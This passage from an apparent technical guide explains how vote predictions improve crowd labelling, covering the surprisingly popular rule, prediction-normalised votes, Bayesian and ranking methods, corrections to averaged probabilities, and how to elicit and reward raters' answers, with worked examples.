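This threshold is 5/6 for Philadelphia and 1/3 for Columbia. In both models it equals the share of yes votes that someone who knew the prior would expect before seeing any evidence. For Philadelphia that is $\tfrac{7}{12}\cdot\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac56$. Someone who had only heard of Philadelphia would expect five-sixths of the votes to be "yes", so a two-thirds majority for "yes" is evidence against that answer.

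### Why the correct answer beats its prediction

Theorem 2 of Prelec and colleagues shows that, for ideal raters and two possible answers, the average prediction always underestimates the vote for the correct answer unless everyone votes for it. The proof has three steps. Suppose that "yes" is correct (if "no" is correct, swap the labels).

**More people vote for an answer when it is true than when it is false.** Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of "yes", and let $h$ be its probability once we learn that one randomly chosen rater voted yes. By Bayes' rule, the vote multiplies the odds by $a/b$:

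$$\frac{h}{1-h}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

So $a$ is larger than $b$ exactly when $h$ is larger than $\pi$. Raters vote yes if they give "yes" a probability above some cutoff, normally one half, and no otherwise. The probability of "yes" given a yes vote, $h$, is therefore above the cutoff, and the probability given a no vote is below it. The prior, $\pi$, is a weighted average of these two probabilities, so it is lower than $h$. In the Philadelphia model, the prior is 7/12, and the probability of "yes" is 2/3 given a yes vote and 1/6 given a no vote.

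**Every prediction lies between the two vote shares.** A rater's prediction is a weighted average of $a$ and $b$, so it cannot be higher than $a$, and it is lower than $a$ unless the rater is certain that "yes" is true. With more than two kinds of evidence, raters first work out how likely another rater is to have each kind. The probability that another rater has evidence $s_j$, according to a rater with evidence $s_k$, is

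$$P(s_j\mid s_k)=\sum_i P(s_j\mid a_i)\,P(a_i\mid s_k)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two possible answers. A rater then adds up the probabilities of all the kinds of evidence that lead to a yes vote. The supplement to the paper by Prelec and colleagues misprints this formula with an extra factor $P(a_i)$. With that factor, a yes voter on Philadelphia would predict 46% yes votes and 6% no votes, which do not add up to 100%. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, give the formula without the extra factor. They also prove that, in a model with two kinds of evidence, the predictions always fall in the order seen above: no voters predict more yes votes than $b$, yes voters predict more than no voters do, and both predict fewer than $a$.

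**The average prediction is therefore too low.** The actual share of yes votes is $a$, because "yes" is true. No prediction exceeds $a$ and some are below it, so their average is below it too. We can also calculate by how much. If $\bar q$ is the average probability that the raters give to the correct answer, then

$$a-M=(1-\bar q)(a-b)$$

On Columbia, the raters give the correct answer an average probability of 1/2, and $a-b$ is also 1/2, so the gap is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, or the 25 points in the table. On Philadelphia, where "no" is correct, the average probability is again 1/2. The share of "no" votes is 1/3 when "no" is correct and would be 1/21 otherwise, a difference of 2/7, so the gap is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac27=\tfrac17$, or about 14 points.

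According to this formula, the gap is large when raters doubt the correct answer and many of them would have voted differently had it been false. On an easy item, nearly everyone is sure of the correct answer, so the gap is close to zero, but the majority label is right anyway. Items on which few raters have relevant evidence are harder. If $a$ and $b$ differ by only 2 points, the gap cannot exceed 2 points, and small errors in the predictions can reverse its sign.

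### What the proof assumes

The raters in the theorem, like those in the two models, all know the prior and both vote shares. Real raters have at best a rough idea of them. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital has probably never considered how many people would believe this if it were false.

The rule works as long as the average prediction falls on the correct side of the actual vote. In the Philadelphia model, the average can be up to 14 points too low and the rule will still select "no". If the yes voters still predict 86% yes votes, the no voters can predict anything above 29%, so the rule can work even if they expect most people to vote no. In the three state-capital studies by Prelec and colleagues, people who marked a statement as true predicted on average that 73% of others would do the same, while those who marked it as false predicted that 49% would mark it as true.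 As in the theory, each group expected its own answer to be more popular than the other group did.

Chen and colleagues prove how much bias another of their procedures can tolerate. It asks raters to predict the average probability that others give to an answer, instead of the share of votes. Individual errors can be large if they are independent of each other and of the raters' own beliefs, because they then cancel out in a large group. What remains is the average error in predicting the probability people give when the answer is true, and the average error when it is false. The sizes of these two errors must add up to less than the difference between the two actual probabilities. For example, if people would give "yes" an average probability of 70% when it is true and 50% when it is false, the two errors must total less than 20 points.

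Votes must also reflect the raters' evidence, and they may not when the prior is strong. Schoenebeck and Tao describe a department that votes on whether to hire a candidate. A member might think there is a 10% chance that the candidate is good, then raise it to 30% after a promising interview. This member would still vote to reject, and so would everyone else, so the votes would not reflect the interviews at all. Schoenebeck and Tao therefore ask each member whether they are more inclined to accept the candidate than before the interview.

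For example, suppose that 54% of interviews go well if the candidate is good and 14% if the candidate is not, so a good interview raises a member's belief that the candidate is good from 10% to 30%. Members whose interview went well predict that 26% of members will be more inclined to accept, and the others predict 16%. If the candidate is good, 54% of members are more inclined to accept, which is above the average prediction of about 22%, so the rule selects "accept". If the candidate is bad, 14% are more inclined to accept, which is below the average prediction of about 18%, so the rule selects "reject".

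Raters' evidence also has to be independent given the truth. Shared background knowledge does not violate this condition if everyone knows that it is shared. Most people know that Philadelphia is a large city, and they expect others to know it too, so their predictions already allow for its effect on the vote. But a misleading cue that raters do not recognise as shared can change the votes without changing the predictions, so the wrong answer may be more popular than raters predicted.

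Chen and colleagues' basic procedure does not require full independence, so each rater's evidence may be related to that of a limited number of other raters, as long as it is nearly independent of everyone else's. They consider this assumption reasonable for product reviews based on each customer's own experience, but not for political beliefs that everyone takes from the same few news sources.

The proof assumes infinitely many raters, so the actual vote share equals the share expected in that world. In a small panel, chance can push the vote to the wrong side of the threshold. The table shows how often this happens in the Philadelphia model, where "yes" is wrong and needs more than 5/6 of the votes to win.

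| Number of raters | Majority vote is wrong | Surprisingly popular rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 13% |
| 11 | 88% | 8% |
| 25 | 96% | 5% |
| 51 | 99% | 0.4% |

With five raters, the rule fails only if all five say yes. On the Columbia question, five raters give the wrong answer 5% of the time under this rule and 21% under a majority vote. These figures assume perfect predictions, so real panels of this size will do worse. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with ideal raters and randomly drawn questions, individuals were right 75% of the time and majority votes 86%. The surprisingly popular rule was almost never wrong in large samples but made some errors in small ones. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that, for a variant that uses the median prediction instead of the average, the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

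The theorem also assumes that all raters draw their evidence from the same distribution. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the rule loses its advantage over majority voting in a finite group of AI models that differ in accuracy, if every model does at least as well as chance and the labels are in random order.

Finally, some raters must have evidence that distinguishes the two worlds. If nobody on the panel has heard of Harrisburg, "no" will get no more votes than it would if Philadelphia were the capital, and the predictions can't expose a wrong majority. For their two-answer procedure, Chen and colleagues require that the vote shares differ between the worlds and that each answer gets some votes in each world. The surprisingly popular rule also needs dissenters. It can't overturn a unanimous "yes" vote, because the average prediction for "yes" can't exceed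 its actual share of 100%.

Even a well-informed panel may have evidence that favors the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, and they suggest wording some questions to reflect this. For example, a survey could ask whether current evidence makes it more likely than not that global temperature will rise by more than 5%, rather than whether it will.

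### Raters who simplify or guess

Averaging over two possible worlds is an unnatural way to make a prediction. Raters may instead assume that their own answer is right and predict the vote on that basis. For Philadelphia, yes voters would then predict 20/21 and no voters 2/3, which makes the average

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac67$$

The prediction is now 86% instead of 81%, and "no" wins by a wider margin. For Columbia, the predictions become 2/3 and 1/6, and their average of 1/2 is still below the actual 2/3. The shortcut is harmless, according to Prelec and colleagues, because the average still underestimates support for the correct answer. Raters who vote for the correct answer are thinking about the actual world and predict the vote accurately, but those who vote for the wrong answer are thinking about a world in which the correct answer is less popular,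 so they underestimate its support.

Other raters may have no idea how people will vote and say 50%. If everyone does this, $M$ is one half and the rule becomes a majority vote, as the economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out to MIT News. Random guesses have the same effect if they average 50%. When only some raters guess, the average moves part of the way towards one half. Suppose that a share $u$ of the raters on Philadelphia say 50%, regardless of how they voted. The average prediction is then

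$$M=(1-u)\cdot\tfrac{17}{21}+u\cdot\tfrac12$$

This falls below the actual vote of 2/3 when $u$ exceeds 6/13, so the rule returns the wrong majority label when more than about 46% of the raters guess. On Columbia, the guesses cannot change the result, because "yes" has more than half of the votes and more than predicted. In general, guesses of 50% can make the rule miss a wrong majority label, but they cannot make it overturn a majority label that it would otherwise accept.

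Predictions near 50% were common in Prelec and colleagues' experiments. On the state capital questions, 36% of predictions were between 40% and 60%, compared with 56% on the general-knowledge questions. Some of these predictions may have been sincere, since opinion is divided on many questions.

Raters may also assume that others think as they do. If they all did so completely, yes voters would predict 100% yes votes and no voters would predict none. The average prediction would then equal the actual vote, and the rule could not choose between the labels. If everyone's prediction instead moves only a fraction $w$ of the way from the ideal value towards 100% for their own label, the average becomes $(1-w)M+wV$ and the prediction gap shrinks to $(1-w)(V-M)$. The gap keeps its sign, so the rule still gives the same label, but other errors can reverse a smaller gap more easily. With $w=\tfrac12$,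 the 14-point gap on Philadelphia would fall to 7 points.

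## Extensions to several labels, rankings and weights for individual raters

The gaps between the labels' actual and predicted vote shares add up to zero, so with two labels only one can win more votes than predicted, but with three or more, several can. Prelec and colleagues note that the correct label still wins more votes than predicted if raters vote according to suitable cutoffs, but a wrong label may do so too.

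In an invented example, raters label a photo of a black bird as a raven, a crow or a jackdaw. They know that 30% of the photos in the collection show ravens, 30% crows and 40% jackdaws. They also know how people tend to vote on each bird:

| Bird in the photo | Vote "raven" | Vote "crow" | Vote "jackdaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Crow | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Jackdaw | 10% | 10% | 80% |

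The photo shows a raven, so 60% of the raters wrongly say "crow". Ideal raters, who weigh the three possibilities by Bayes' rule as in the previous section, would make these predictions:

| | "Raven" | "Crow" | "Jackdaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by raven voters | 14.6% | 46.9% | 38.5% |
| Predicted by crow voters | 14.2% | 60.2% | 25.6% |
| Predicted by jackdaw voters | 11.4% | 25.0% | 63.6% |
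| Average prediction | 13.7% | 50.5% | 35.8% |
| Actual votes | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Prediction gap | +6.3 points | +9.5 points | −15.8 points |

"Raven" and "crow" both beat their predictions. Choosing the label with the largest gap would return "crow", which is wrong.

### The prediction-normalised vote

Theorem 3 of Prelec and colleagues solves this problem with a score for each label, the prediction-normalised vote. Let $f_k$ be the share of votes for label $k$, and let $g_{ki}$ be the share that voters for $k$ predict, on average, for label $i$. The score is

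$$N_k=f_k\sum_i\frac{g_{ki}}{g_{ik}}$$

and the label with the highest score wins. Each fraction compares two groups' predictions about each other. For "raven", the first fraction is 1 (the raven voters compared with themselves). The second divides the crow votes that raven voters predict by the raven votes that crow voters predict, and the third does the same with jackdaw voters:

$$N_{\text{raven}}=0.2\left(1+\frac{46.9}{14.2}+\frac{38.5}{11.4}\right)\approx1.54$$

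$$N_{\text{crow}}=0.6\left(1+\frac{14.2}{46.9}+\frac{25.6}{25.0}\right)\approx1.40$$

"Jackdaw" scores 0.45, so the rule correctly selects "raven".

The fractions work because of Bayes' rule. If $P(k)$ is the share of votes that label $k$ gets across the whole collection, then for ideal raters $g_{ki}/g_{ik}$ equals $P(i)/P(k)$. The shares $P(i)$ add up to 1, so the sum of the fractions is $1/P(k)$ and the score is $f_k/P(k)$, the actual vote divided by the vote we would expect before seeing the photo. "Raven" gets 20% of the votes on this photo and 13% across the collection, so its score is 1.54, higher than the 1.40 for "crow", which gets 60% here and 43% across the collection.

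The same ratio measures how strongly each group's evidence favoured the correct answer, "raven". Before looking, everyone gave "raven" a probability of 30%. Raven voters raised it to 46%, which is 1.54 times as high. Crow voters raised it to 42%, and jackdaw voters lowered it to 14%. The rule therefore picks the label whose voters give the correct answer the highest probability.

This group must also be the one that voted for the correct answer. The theorem therefore adds the condition that voters for each label must give that label a higher probability than any other group gives it. Prelec and colleagues show how the rule fails without this condition. In their counterexample, voters for the first answer give it a probability of 40%, while voters for the second answer give the first 45% and their own 55%. If the first answer is correct, the second group is the least surprised, and the rule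 wrongly selects the second answer. Groups with strong evidence against a third option could easily produce this pattern, because ruling out that option raises the probability of both remaining answers.

The score and the surprisingly popular rule always select the same answer when there are two labels, but with more labels the score depends on finer details of the predictions. To estimate $g_{ki}$, the analyst averages the predictions of the people who voted for $k$, so the estimate for a rare label may depend on only two or three people. The formula also divides by predictions that may be small. In the bird example, "crow" would win if the crow voters predicted 18% raven votes instead of 14%, and four percentage points fewer crow votes.

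Prelec and colleagues also sketch, without a formal proof, a method for questions with more answers than kinds of evidence. Suppose that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, one third of the time or half of the time, with all three equally likely beforehand. Each person sees one toss. Those who see heads think the first coin most likely, and those who see tails favour the second, so nobody would vote for the fair coin. But if everyone reports the toss, a probability for each coin and a prediction of the others' tosses, the analyst can work out each coin's ratio of heads to tails:

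$$\frac{P(\text{heads}\mid\text{coin})}{P(\text{tails}\mid\text{coin})}=\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{heads})}{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{tails})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{heads}\mid\text{tails})}{P(\text{tails}\mid\text{heads})}$$

The last fraction comes from the predictions and equals 1 here. People give the first coin a probability of 4/9 after heads and 2/9 after tails, so its ratio is 2. The second coin's ratio is 1/2 and the fair coin's is 1. If half of the reported tosses are heads, the ratio of heads to tails is 1, which matches only the fair coin. A labelling team could use this method only if it could list the kinds of evidence and ask raters which kind they had.

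### A statistical model of votes and predictions

The rules so far return a label without estimating how likely it is to be correct. They treat a gap of one point the same as a gap of thirty, even though errors in the predictions could easily produce the smaller gap. McCoy and Prelec's possible worlds model is a statistical model that returns a probability for each label.

The model's unknowns for each item are the correct label, its prior probability, the two vote shares that the raters would produce if "yes" were true or false, and the amount of noise in their replies. The analyst assumes almost nothing about them beforehand except that each piece of evidence is more common when the label it favours is true, which leaves open whether the majority is right. A computer tries tens of thousands of combinations of the unknowns, visiting each in proportion to how well it explains the replies.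 The estimated probability of "yes" is the share of visits in which "yes" is the correct label.

The model treats each vote prediction as the ideal prediction plus random noise:

$$m_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(m_{k},\,\sigma^2\right)\ \text{restricted to } 0\le m_i\le 1$$

Here $m_k$ is the prediction that an ideal rater with evidence $k$ would make, and the model estimates the variance $\sigma^2$ from the replies. If people who voted the same way make similar predictions, the estimated noise is small and the predictions strongly constrain the unknown vote shares. When their predictions are scattered, many combinations of vote shares fit about equally well, and the probability moves towards the middle. Votes can also be noisy, so a rater may occasionally vote against their own evidence. When raters state their confidence, the model treats it, like the predictions, as the ideal value plus noise.

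This noise is independent across raters, which fits raters who misjudge the vote in different directions. But if most raters overestimate the same label, the model has no separate term for their shared bias, so at least part of that bias will show up in the estimated prior or vote shares.

McCoy and Prelec tested the model on the 490 items from the seven experiments of Prelec and colleagues. Applied to each item separately, it made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 210 items with confidence ratings, it made 30% fewer errors than a majority vote and 20% fewer than averaging the raters' probabilities. (The earlier paper reports 290 such items, but its three studies with confidence ratings contain 50, 80 and 80.) The model's labels did not differ significantly from those of the surprisingly popular rule, but its probabilities were closer to the truth in every study than the rule's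 all-or-nothing answers.

Confidence ratings hardly changed the results, but the raters' predictions mattered far more. When McCoy and Prelec removed the predictions, the model's probabilities ranked the items almost exactly as the vote shares did, with a median correlation of 0.995.

If the same people rate many items, the model can also estimate each rater's expertise $I$, between 0 and 1. A rater who would otherwise have a probability $p$ of receiving the evidence that favours the correct label now has a probability of

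$$p+I\,(1-p)$$

On a misleading item with $p=0.4$, a rater with expertise 0.5 receives the right evidence 70% of the time. Across the 220 respondents, estimated expertise correlated with actual accuracy at 0.79. Using the estimates also improved the labels, but only slightly outside two of the state-capital studies.

Bayesian cultural consensus, a rival model that uses only votes, infers the answers that a group shares and gives more weight to people who know them. It matched the possible worlds model on most studies, and its estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.74 with their accuracy. But its performance depended on how the questions were worded. McCoy and Prelec reversed half of the items in each study, so that "Birmingham is the capital of Alabama" would become "Birmingham is not the capital of Alabama", and swapped the answers to match. The rival model then did no better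 than chance in four of the seven studies, because it had relied on a consistent tendency to answer "true". The reversal had almost no effect on the possible worlds model.

All of these items had two labels. McCoy and Prelec describe how to extend the model to more than two, but did not test this in the paper. In the journal version, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* (2024), they again stress that the model does not favour majority opinion.

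### Rankings

Some tasks ask raters to put items in order, such as from least to most severe. Each order could count as a label, but four items have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, and raters cannot predict a vote share for every one. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) instead apply the rule to two items at a time in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* With four items, this means answering six questions of the form "does $a$ rank above $b$?"

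They also ask for simpler predictions that don't require percentages. For example, people vote by naming the most populous of four countries or by ranking all four, then predict either the most common first choice or a whole ranking.

The rule needs percentages, however, so Hosseini and colleagues assign them using two fixed numbers, $\alpha$ (above one half) and $\beta$ (below one half). The table shows the share of voters for "$a$ above $b$" that they attribute to each reply:

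| Rater's own order | Rater predicts that others put $a$ first | Rater predicts that others put $b$ first |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ above $b$ | $\alpha$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| $b$ above $a$ | $1-\beta$ | $\beta$ |

If the actual share of votes for "$a$ above $b$" is at least as high as the average of these numbers, the method puts $a$ first. Suppose that $a$ belongs first but only 40% of voters say so, and that everyone predicts that others will put $b$ first. With $\alpha=0.65$ and $\beta=0.4$, the average prediction is $0.4\cdot0.35+0.6\cdot0.4=38\%$. This is below 40%, so the method gets the order right. With $\beta=0.45$, the average would be 41% and the method would get the order wrong. The result can therefore depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which Hosseini and colleagues chose with the help of 15 questions with known answers.

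The method also works with partial votes. When people name only their first choice, it compares $a$ and $b$ using only the people who chose one of them. If someone predicts a third item as the most common choice, that prediction counts as 50%. The six comparisons may contradict each other, with $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$. The method then picks the item that wins the most comparisons as the top item.

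Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 720 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of 60 questions, workers compared four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. Every question received 20 responses in each of six formats. In two of the formats, workers voted without making predictions.

On average, the individual votes and predictions were about as inaccurate as random guessing, which would name the wrong top item 75% of the time and put three of the six pairs in the wrong order. Combining them gave significantly lower error, and for each type of vote the error fell as the predictions became more detailed. With ranked votes and ranked predictions, the method beat all six conventional voting rules that Hosseini and colleagues tried, although those rules used three times as many votes. Its advantage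 in recovering the whole order held for countries, films and paintings, but its advantage in finding the top item held only for countries and films.

Workers took longer to make more detailed predictions. They rated the formats as similarly difficult overall, but when Hosseini and colleagues compared each worker's ratings of two formats, workers tended to find ranked votes harder than naming a first choice. Asking for a first-choice vote and a ranked prediction gave significantly more accurate results than asking for a ranked vote and a first-choice prediction, and was about equally difficult. A team that can collect only one ranking per rater may therefore do better to use it for the prediction of how others will vote.

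These results cover rankings of four items. Hosseini and colleagues report that they have since extended the method to longer lists by using partial rankings, in which each voter orders only some of the items. They have also derived how many voters the method needs if experts and non-experts form separate clusters.

### Correcting an average for shared information

When raters give a probability or a score instead of a label, the usual summary is the average. An average also counts shared information repeatedly. In the model used by Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, everyone sees the same shared evidence, which suggests a probability of $s$, and each rater $i$ also has private evidence suggesting $t_i$. The private evidence is right on average, so its mean is the true probability $\theta$. Each rater gives the private evidence a weight of $\omega$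 and reports

$$x_i=(1-\omega)s+\omega t_i$$

In a large crowd, the average is $\bar x=(1-\omega)s+\omega\theta$. If the shared evidence suggests $s=60\%$, the truth is $\theta=40\%$ and both kinds of evidence get equal weight ($\omega=1/2$), the average is 50%, no matter how many people take part.

Raters can reveal this error by predicting the average of the others' estimates. A rater's best guess of other people's private evidence is his or her own estimate, so the prediction is

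$$z_i=(1-\omega)s+\omega x_i$$

In the example, the average prediction is 55%, which is 5 points above the actual average. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\bar x-\bar z=\omega(\theta-\bar x)$$

The difference points from the average towards the truth, but covers only a fraction $\omega$ of the distance. Palley and Soll use this in a 2019 procedure called minimal pivoting, whose formula Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, reproduce. It adds the difference to the average:

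$$\bar x+(\bar x-\bar z)$$

The example then gives 45%, halfway between the average and the truth. Because $\omega$ cannot exceed 1, the correction never overshoots the truth in this model. An analyst who knew $\omega$ could divide the difference by it and get exactly 40%, but $\omega$ varies between, for example, experts and lay people. Martinie and colleagues report that Palley and Soll's cautious version beat simple averaging on a cost-estimation task and on sports predictions.

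Peker's own method, the Surprising Overshoot algorithm, estimates the truth from the share of raters who overpredict the group's average. In this model, raters overpredict the average if and only if their own estimates are above the truth. In the example, anyone whose estimate is above 40% expects an average above 50%. If 70% of raters overpredict the average, then 70% of the estimates are above the truth, so the algorithm returns the estimate at the 30th percentile. Peker found that it beat the simple average and the median, and compared well with other methods when estimates were widely spread. It needs a moderate to large group, because a small one may have no estimate close to the truth.

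### Identifying informed raters by their predictions

The methods above treat all raters alike, but predictions can also help identify the better-informed ones. In the two-label model of the previous section, the more probability raters give to the wrong answer, the worse they predict the vote. On the Philadelphia question, ideal raters who vote no are wrong about the vote by about 5 points, and those who vote yes by 19. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) likewise propose that people can use how well someone predicts others as a cue to that person's own accuracy.

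Palley and Satopää (2023) use this idea to weight raters. Their method, knowledge-weighting, as Peker describes it, chooses the weights that make the raters' combined prediction of the group average as accurate as possible, then applies the same weights to their estimates. This should work because, in Peker's model, a weighted average of the predictions equals $(1-\omega)s$ plus $\omega$ times the weighted average of the estimates, and it matches the actual group average only if the weighted estimate equals $\theta$. In the example, a rater whose own estimate is 40% predicts an average of 50%, and both figures are correct.

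Martinie and colleagues use a simpler sign of expertise, the distance between a rater's estimate and his or her prediction of the average. Their meta-probability weighting gives each rater the weight

$$w_i=\frac{|x_i-z_i|}{\sum_j|x_j-z_j|}$$

In their model, this distance is proportional to how far the private evidence moved the rater from the common prior. A rater with no private evidence expects others to give the same estimate and gets no weight. Experts get more weight on average because their evidence moves them further. But the distance does not depend on whether the evidence was right, and a rater who misunderstands the prediction question may also get a large weight. Martinie and colleagues therefore claim an improvement across many questions but do not guarantee one on any particular question.

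The models of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions, which a simple average left undecided, show these corrections at work. If ideal raters also predict the average probability of "yes", the results are:

| Probability of "yes" | Philadelphia (correct answer: no) | Columbia (correct answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 50% | 50% |
| Average that raters predict | 57% | 38% |
| Minimal pivoting | 43% | 63% |
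| Meta-probability weighting | 31% | 57% |
| Surprising Overshoot | 17% | 67% |

The estimates from all three methods move to the correct side of 50%. But they remain far from the 0% or 100% that an analyst who knew the whole model and had unlimited raters would reach.

Forecasters often push averages towards the extremes for this reason. Martinie and colleagues did so with the formula

$$t(p)=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}$$

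with $a=2.5$, a value from earlier research, which turns 70% into 89%. They tested their weighting on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, at five levels of difficulty, with 459 participants from Mechanical Turk. They scored accuracy from 0 to 100, based on the squared distance between each probability and the truth. With this adjustment, their method scored 6.2 points more than the equally adjusted simple average and 3.4 points more than adjusted minimal pivoting. It had no clear advantage on the easiest statements, where most people know the answer and there are few hidden experts to find. At the other four levels it had the highest score, though at the fourth level it was not significantly ahead of every rival.

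In a later paper, *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022), Wilkening, Martinie and Howe again use predictions of the average forecast to find and weight expert forecasters on single questions. According to Peker, their method, the Surprisingly Confident algorithm, gives more weight to better-informed judgments to select the correct answer, not to estimate a probability.

### Categories, probabilities and severity scores

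Labels with no natural order, such as the three birds, need the prediction-normalised vote, because an average of "raven" and "jackdaw" has no meaning. With two labels, a team can use the surprisingly popular rule if it needs only an answer, or the possible worlds model if it also wants a probability, for instance to decide which items to review first. The Surprisingly Confident algorithm also selects a label, but it requires raters to state probabilities.

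Meta-probability weighting, knowledge-weighting and the Surprising Overshoot algorithm suit tasks in which raters report the probability of an event. For severity scores, minimal pivoting is the most direct choice, since it needs only the raters' average score and their average prediction of that score, and it has worked on cost estimates as well as probabilities. If raters give an item an average score of 4 out of 10 but expect an average of 3, the corrected score is 5. The corrected score can fall outside the scale. For example, an average of 1 with an expected average of 3 gives −1, which the team would have to raise to the scale's minimum. Any error in the average prediction also shifts the corrected score by the same amount in the opposite direction, so if raters expect an average that is one point too low, the corrected score will be one point too high.

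Numbering ordered categories such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe" from 1 to 3 lets a team average the ratings, but it assumes that the step from mild to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to severe. If that is doubtful, the team can split the scale into two-label questions ("at least moderate?" and "severe?") or ask raters to rank several items against each other.

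## How to ask for confidence and predictions, and reward honest answers

All of these methods depend on what raters understand the questions to mean. Prelec and colleagues used a different format in almost every study:

| Study | Confidence | Vote prediction |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals, on paper | not asked | percentage of participants in the experiment who will answer "true" |
| State capitals, on a computer | any number from 50% to 100% | percentage of other people who thought the statement true, from 1% to 100% |
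| General knowledge | six steps, from "a coin toss" (about 50%) to "certain" (about 100%) | percentage of people who guessed "true" |
| Skin lesions | six steps, from "absolutely uncertain" to "absolutely certain" | eleven points, from perfect agreement on "benign" to perfect agreement on "malignant" |
| Art prices | not asked | percentage of art professionals, and of MIT students, who would choose a price above $30,000 |

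Letting raters choose any figure from 50% to 100% keeps the most detail, but they have to be comfortable with percentages. The six general-knowledge steps give raters words to guide them but are less precise, and the rounding can change a label. In the model of the Philadelphia question, yes voters are 67% confident and no voters 83%, which round to 70% and 80% on the six steps. With two yes voters and one no voter, the log-odds rule returns "no" by odds of 5 to 4 on the exact figures, but "yes" by about 5.4 to 4 on the rounded ones.

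The dermatologists' confidence scale has no percentages, so an analyst can rank the answers but must assign a probability to "absolutely certain" and the other labels before checking calibration or adding up log-odds. Their eleven-point prediction scale is less of a problem. If each step stands for ten percentage points, the Philadelphia predictions of 86% and 71% become 90% and 70%, and the average moves only from 81% to 83%. Rounding matters more when the gap between actual and predicted agreement is only a few points and everyone picks the same step, because the rounding errors then don't cancel.

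The prediction question also has to name the group whose votes the analyst will count. Suppose 60% of dermatologists correctly call a lesion malignant, and they expect this answer from 50% of dermatologists but 70% of all doctors. Asking them about "other dermatologists" gives a prediction gap of +10 points for "malignant", while asking about "other doctors" gives −10 points and the wrong label. The general-knowledge survey asked about "people", which leaves raters to guess who is meant. The art study described both groups and asked about each separately, and Prelec and colleagues suggest telling raters who else is in their sample.

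Raters should give both answers before they see anyone else's vote. A rater who has seen the tally can repeat it as their prediction, and if everyone does, the average prediction equals the actual vote and the gap disappears. The tally may also sway raters' own labels, so their errors are no longer independent.

### Order, time and fatigue

Prelec and colleagues say they lack the evidence to recommend one way of asking for predictions. They speculate that raters may confuse how sure they are with how many people will agree, and that it might help not to ask for confidence first. They did ask for confidence first in their state-capital and general-knowledge surveys. The probability that people gave to "true" correlated with the share of "true" votes they predicted, at 0.64 for state capitals and 0.48 for general knowledge. The corresponding correlation for skin lesions was 0.87. But these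 correlations don't show how much raters confuse the two questions, since ideal raters who think an answer more probable also predict more votes for it. A team could find out by asking for predictions first from a random half of its raters.

The general-knowledge respondents took an average of 17 seconds per item to vote, state their confidence and predict the vote. They received a flat fee of $5 for 80 items, which took about 23 minutes. Prelec and colleagues don't report times for their pilot surveys, in which people only voted, so it is unclear how much time the two extra questions added. In the ranking experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, more detailed predictions took longer.

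Tired raters may stop thinking about the prediction and enter the same number every time. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking people who do this to consider whether the number reflects what they believe. Shuffling the items for each respondent, as the general-knowledge and skin-lesion surveys did, spreads any fatigue across the items. The paper survey listed the states alphabetically, so everyone who worked down the sheet reached Wyoming last.

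### How raters predict other people's votes

People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. McCoy and Prelec cite a study that asked undergraduates whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of students would agree, while those who refused predicted 30%.

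The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that there need be nothing false about this. One's own answer is a sample of one from the group, and a rational person uses it. Suppose that a rater considers every possible split of the vote equally likely, and then learns of $n$ votes, of which $y$ are "yes". The expected share of yes votes is

$$\frac{y+1}{n+2}$$

A rater who knows only their own vote should therefore predict that 67% of peers will vote yes after voting yes, and 33% after voting no. This 34-point difference is close to the 31 points in the sign study. However, the students presumably knew something else about their peers, which should reduce the weight they give their own answers. For example, a rater who had also seen ten other votes split evenly would predict 54% after voting yes and 46% after voting no.

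Raters over-project if they rely on their own answer more than this kind of calculation justifies. Prelec and colleagues' data show how far predictions differed between the two sides:

| Study and label predicted | Predicted share, by those who chose the label | Predicted share, by those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals, "true" | 73% | 49% |
| General knowledge, "true" | 59% | 45% |
| Skin lesions, "malignant" | 79% | 34% |
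| Art prices, "expensive" (MIT students) | 46% | 22% |
| Art prices, "expensive" (professionals) | 53% | 14% |

The differences are widest for the dermatologists and the art professionals, but the predictions would differ even if nobody projected. These are averages over many items, and a dermatologist mostly says "malignant" about lesions that look malignant to colleagues too. The wider differences therefore don't show that experts over-project more.

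If everyone over-projects equally, the prediction gap shrinks but keeps its sign, as an earlier section showed. Unequal over-projection can change the rule's answer. In the Philadelphia model, if only the yes voters over-project, the average predicted share of yes votes rises and the correct answer, "no", wins more easily. But if only the no voters over-project, their predictions can fall below 29%, and the rule then wrongly returns "yes". Prelec and colleagues suggest encouraging raters to consider whether they are in the minority and what people unlike them might think.

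### Paying for accurate confidence

When the team knows the correct labels, it can pay raters in a way that makes honest confidence the best policy. The computer survey on state capitals used a version of the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. For stated confidence $c$, a respondent earned

$$25-100(1-c)^2\ \text{points if right},\qquad 25-100c^2\ \text{points if wrong}$$

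Suppose that a respondent really has an 80% chance of being right. The last column gives the average score for each possible report:

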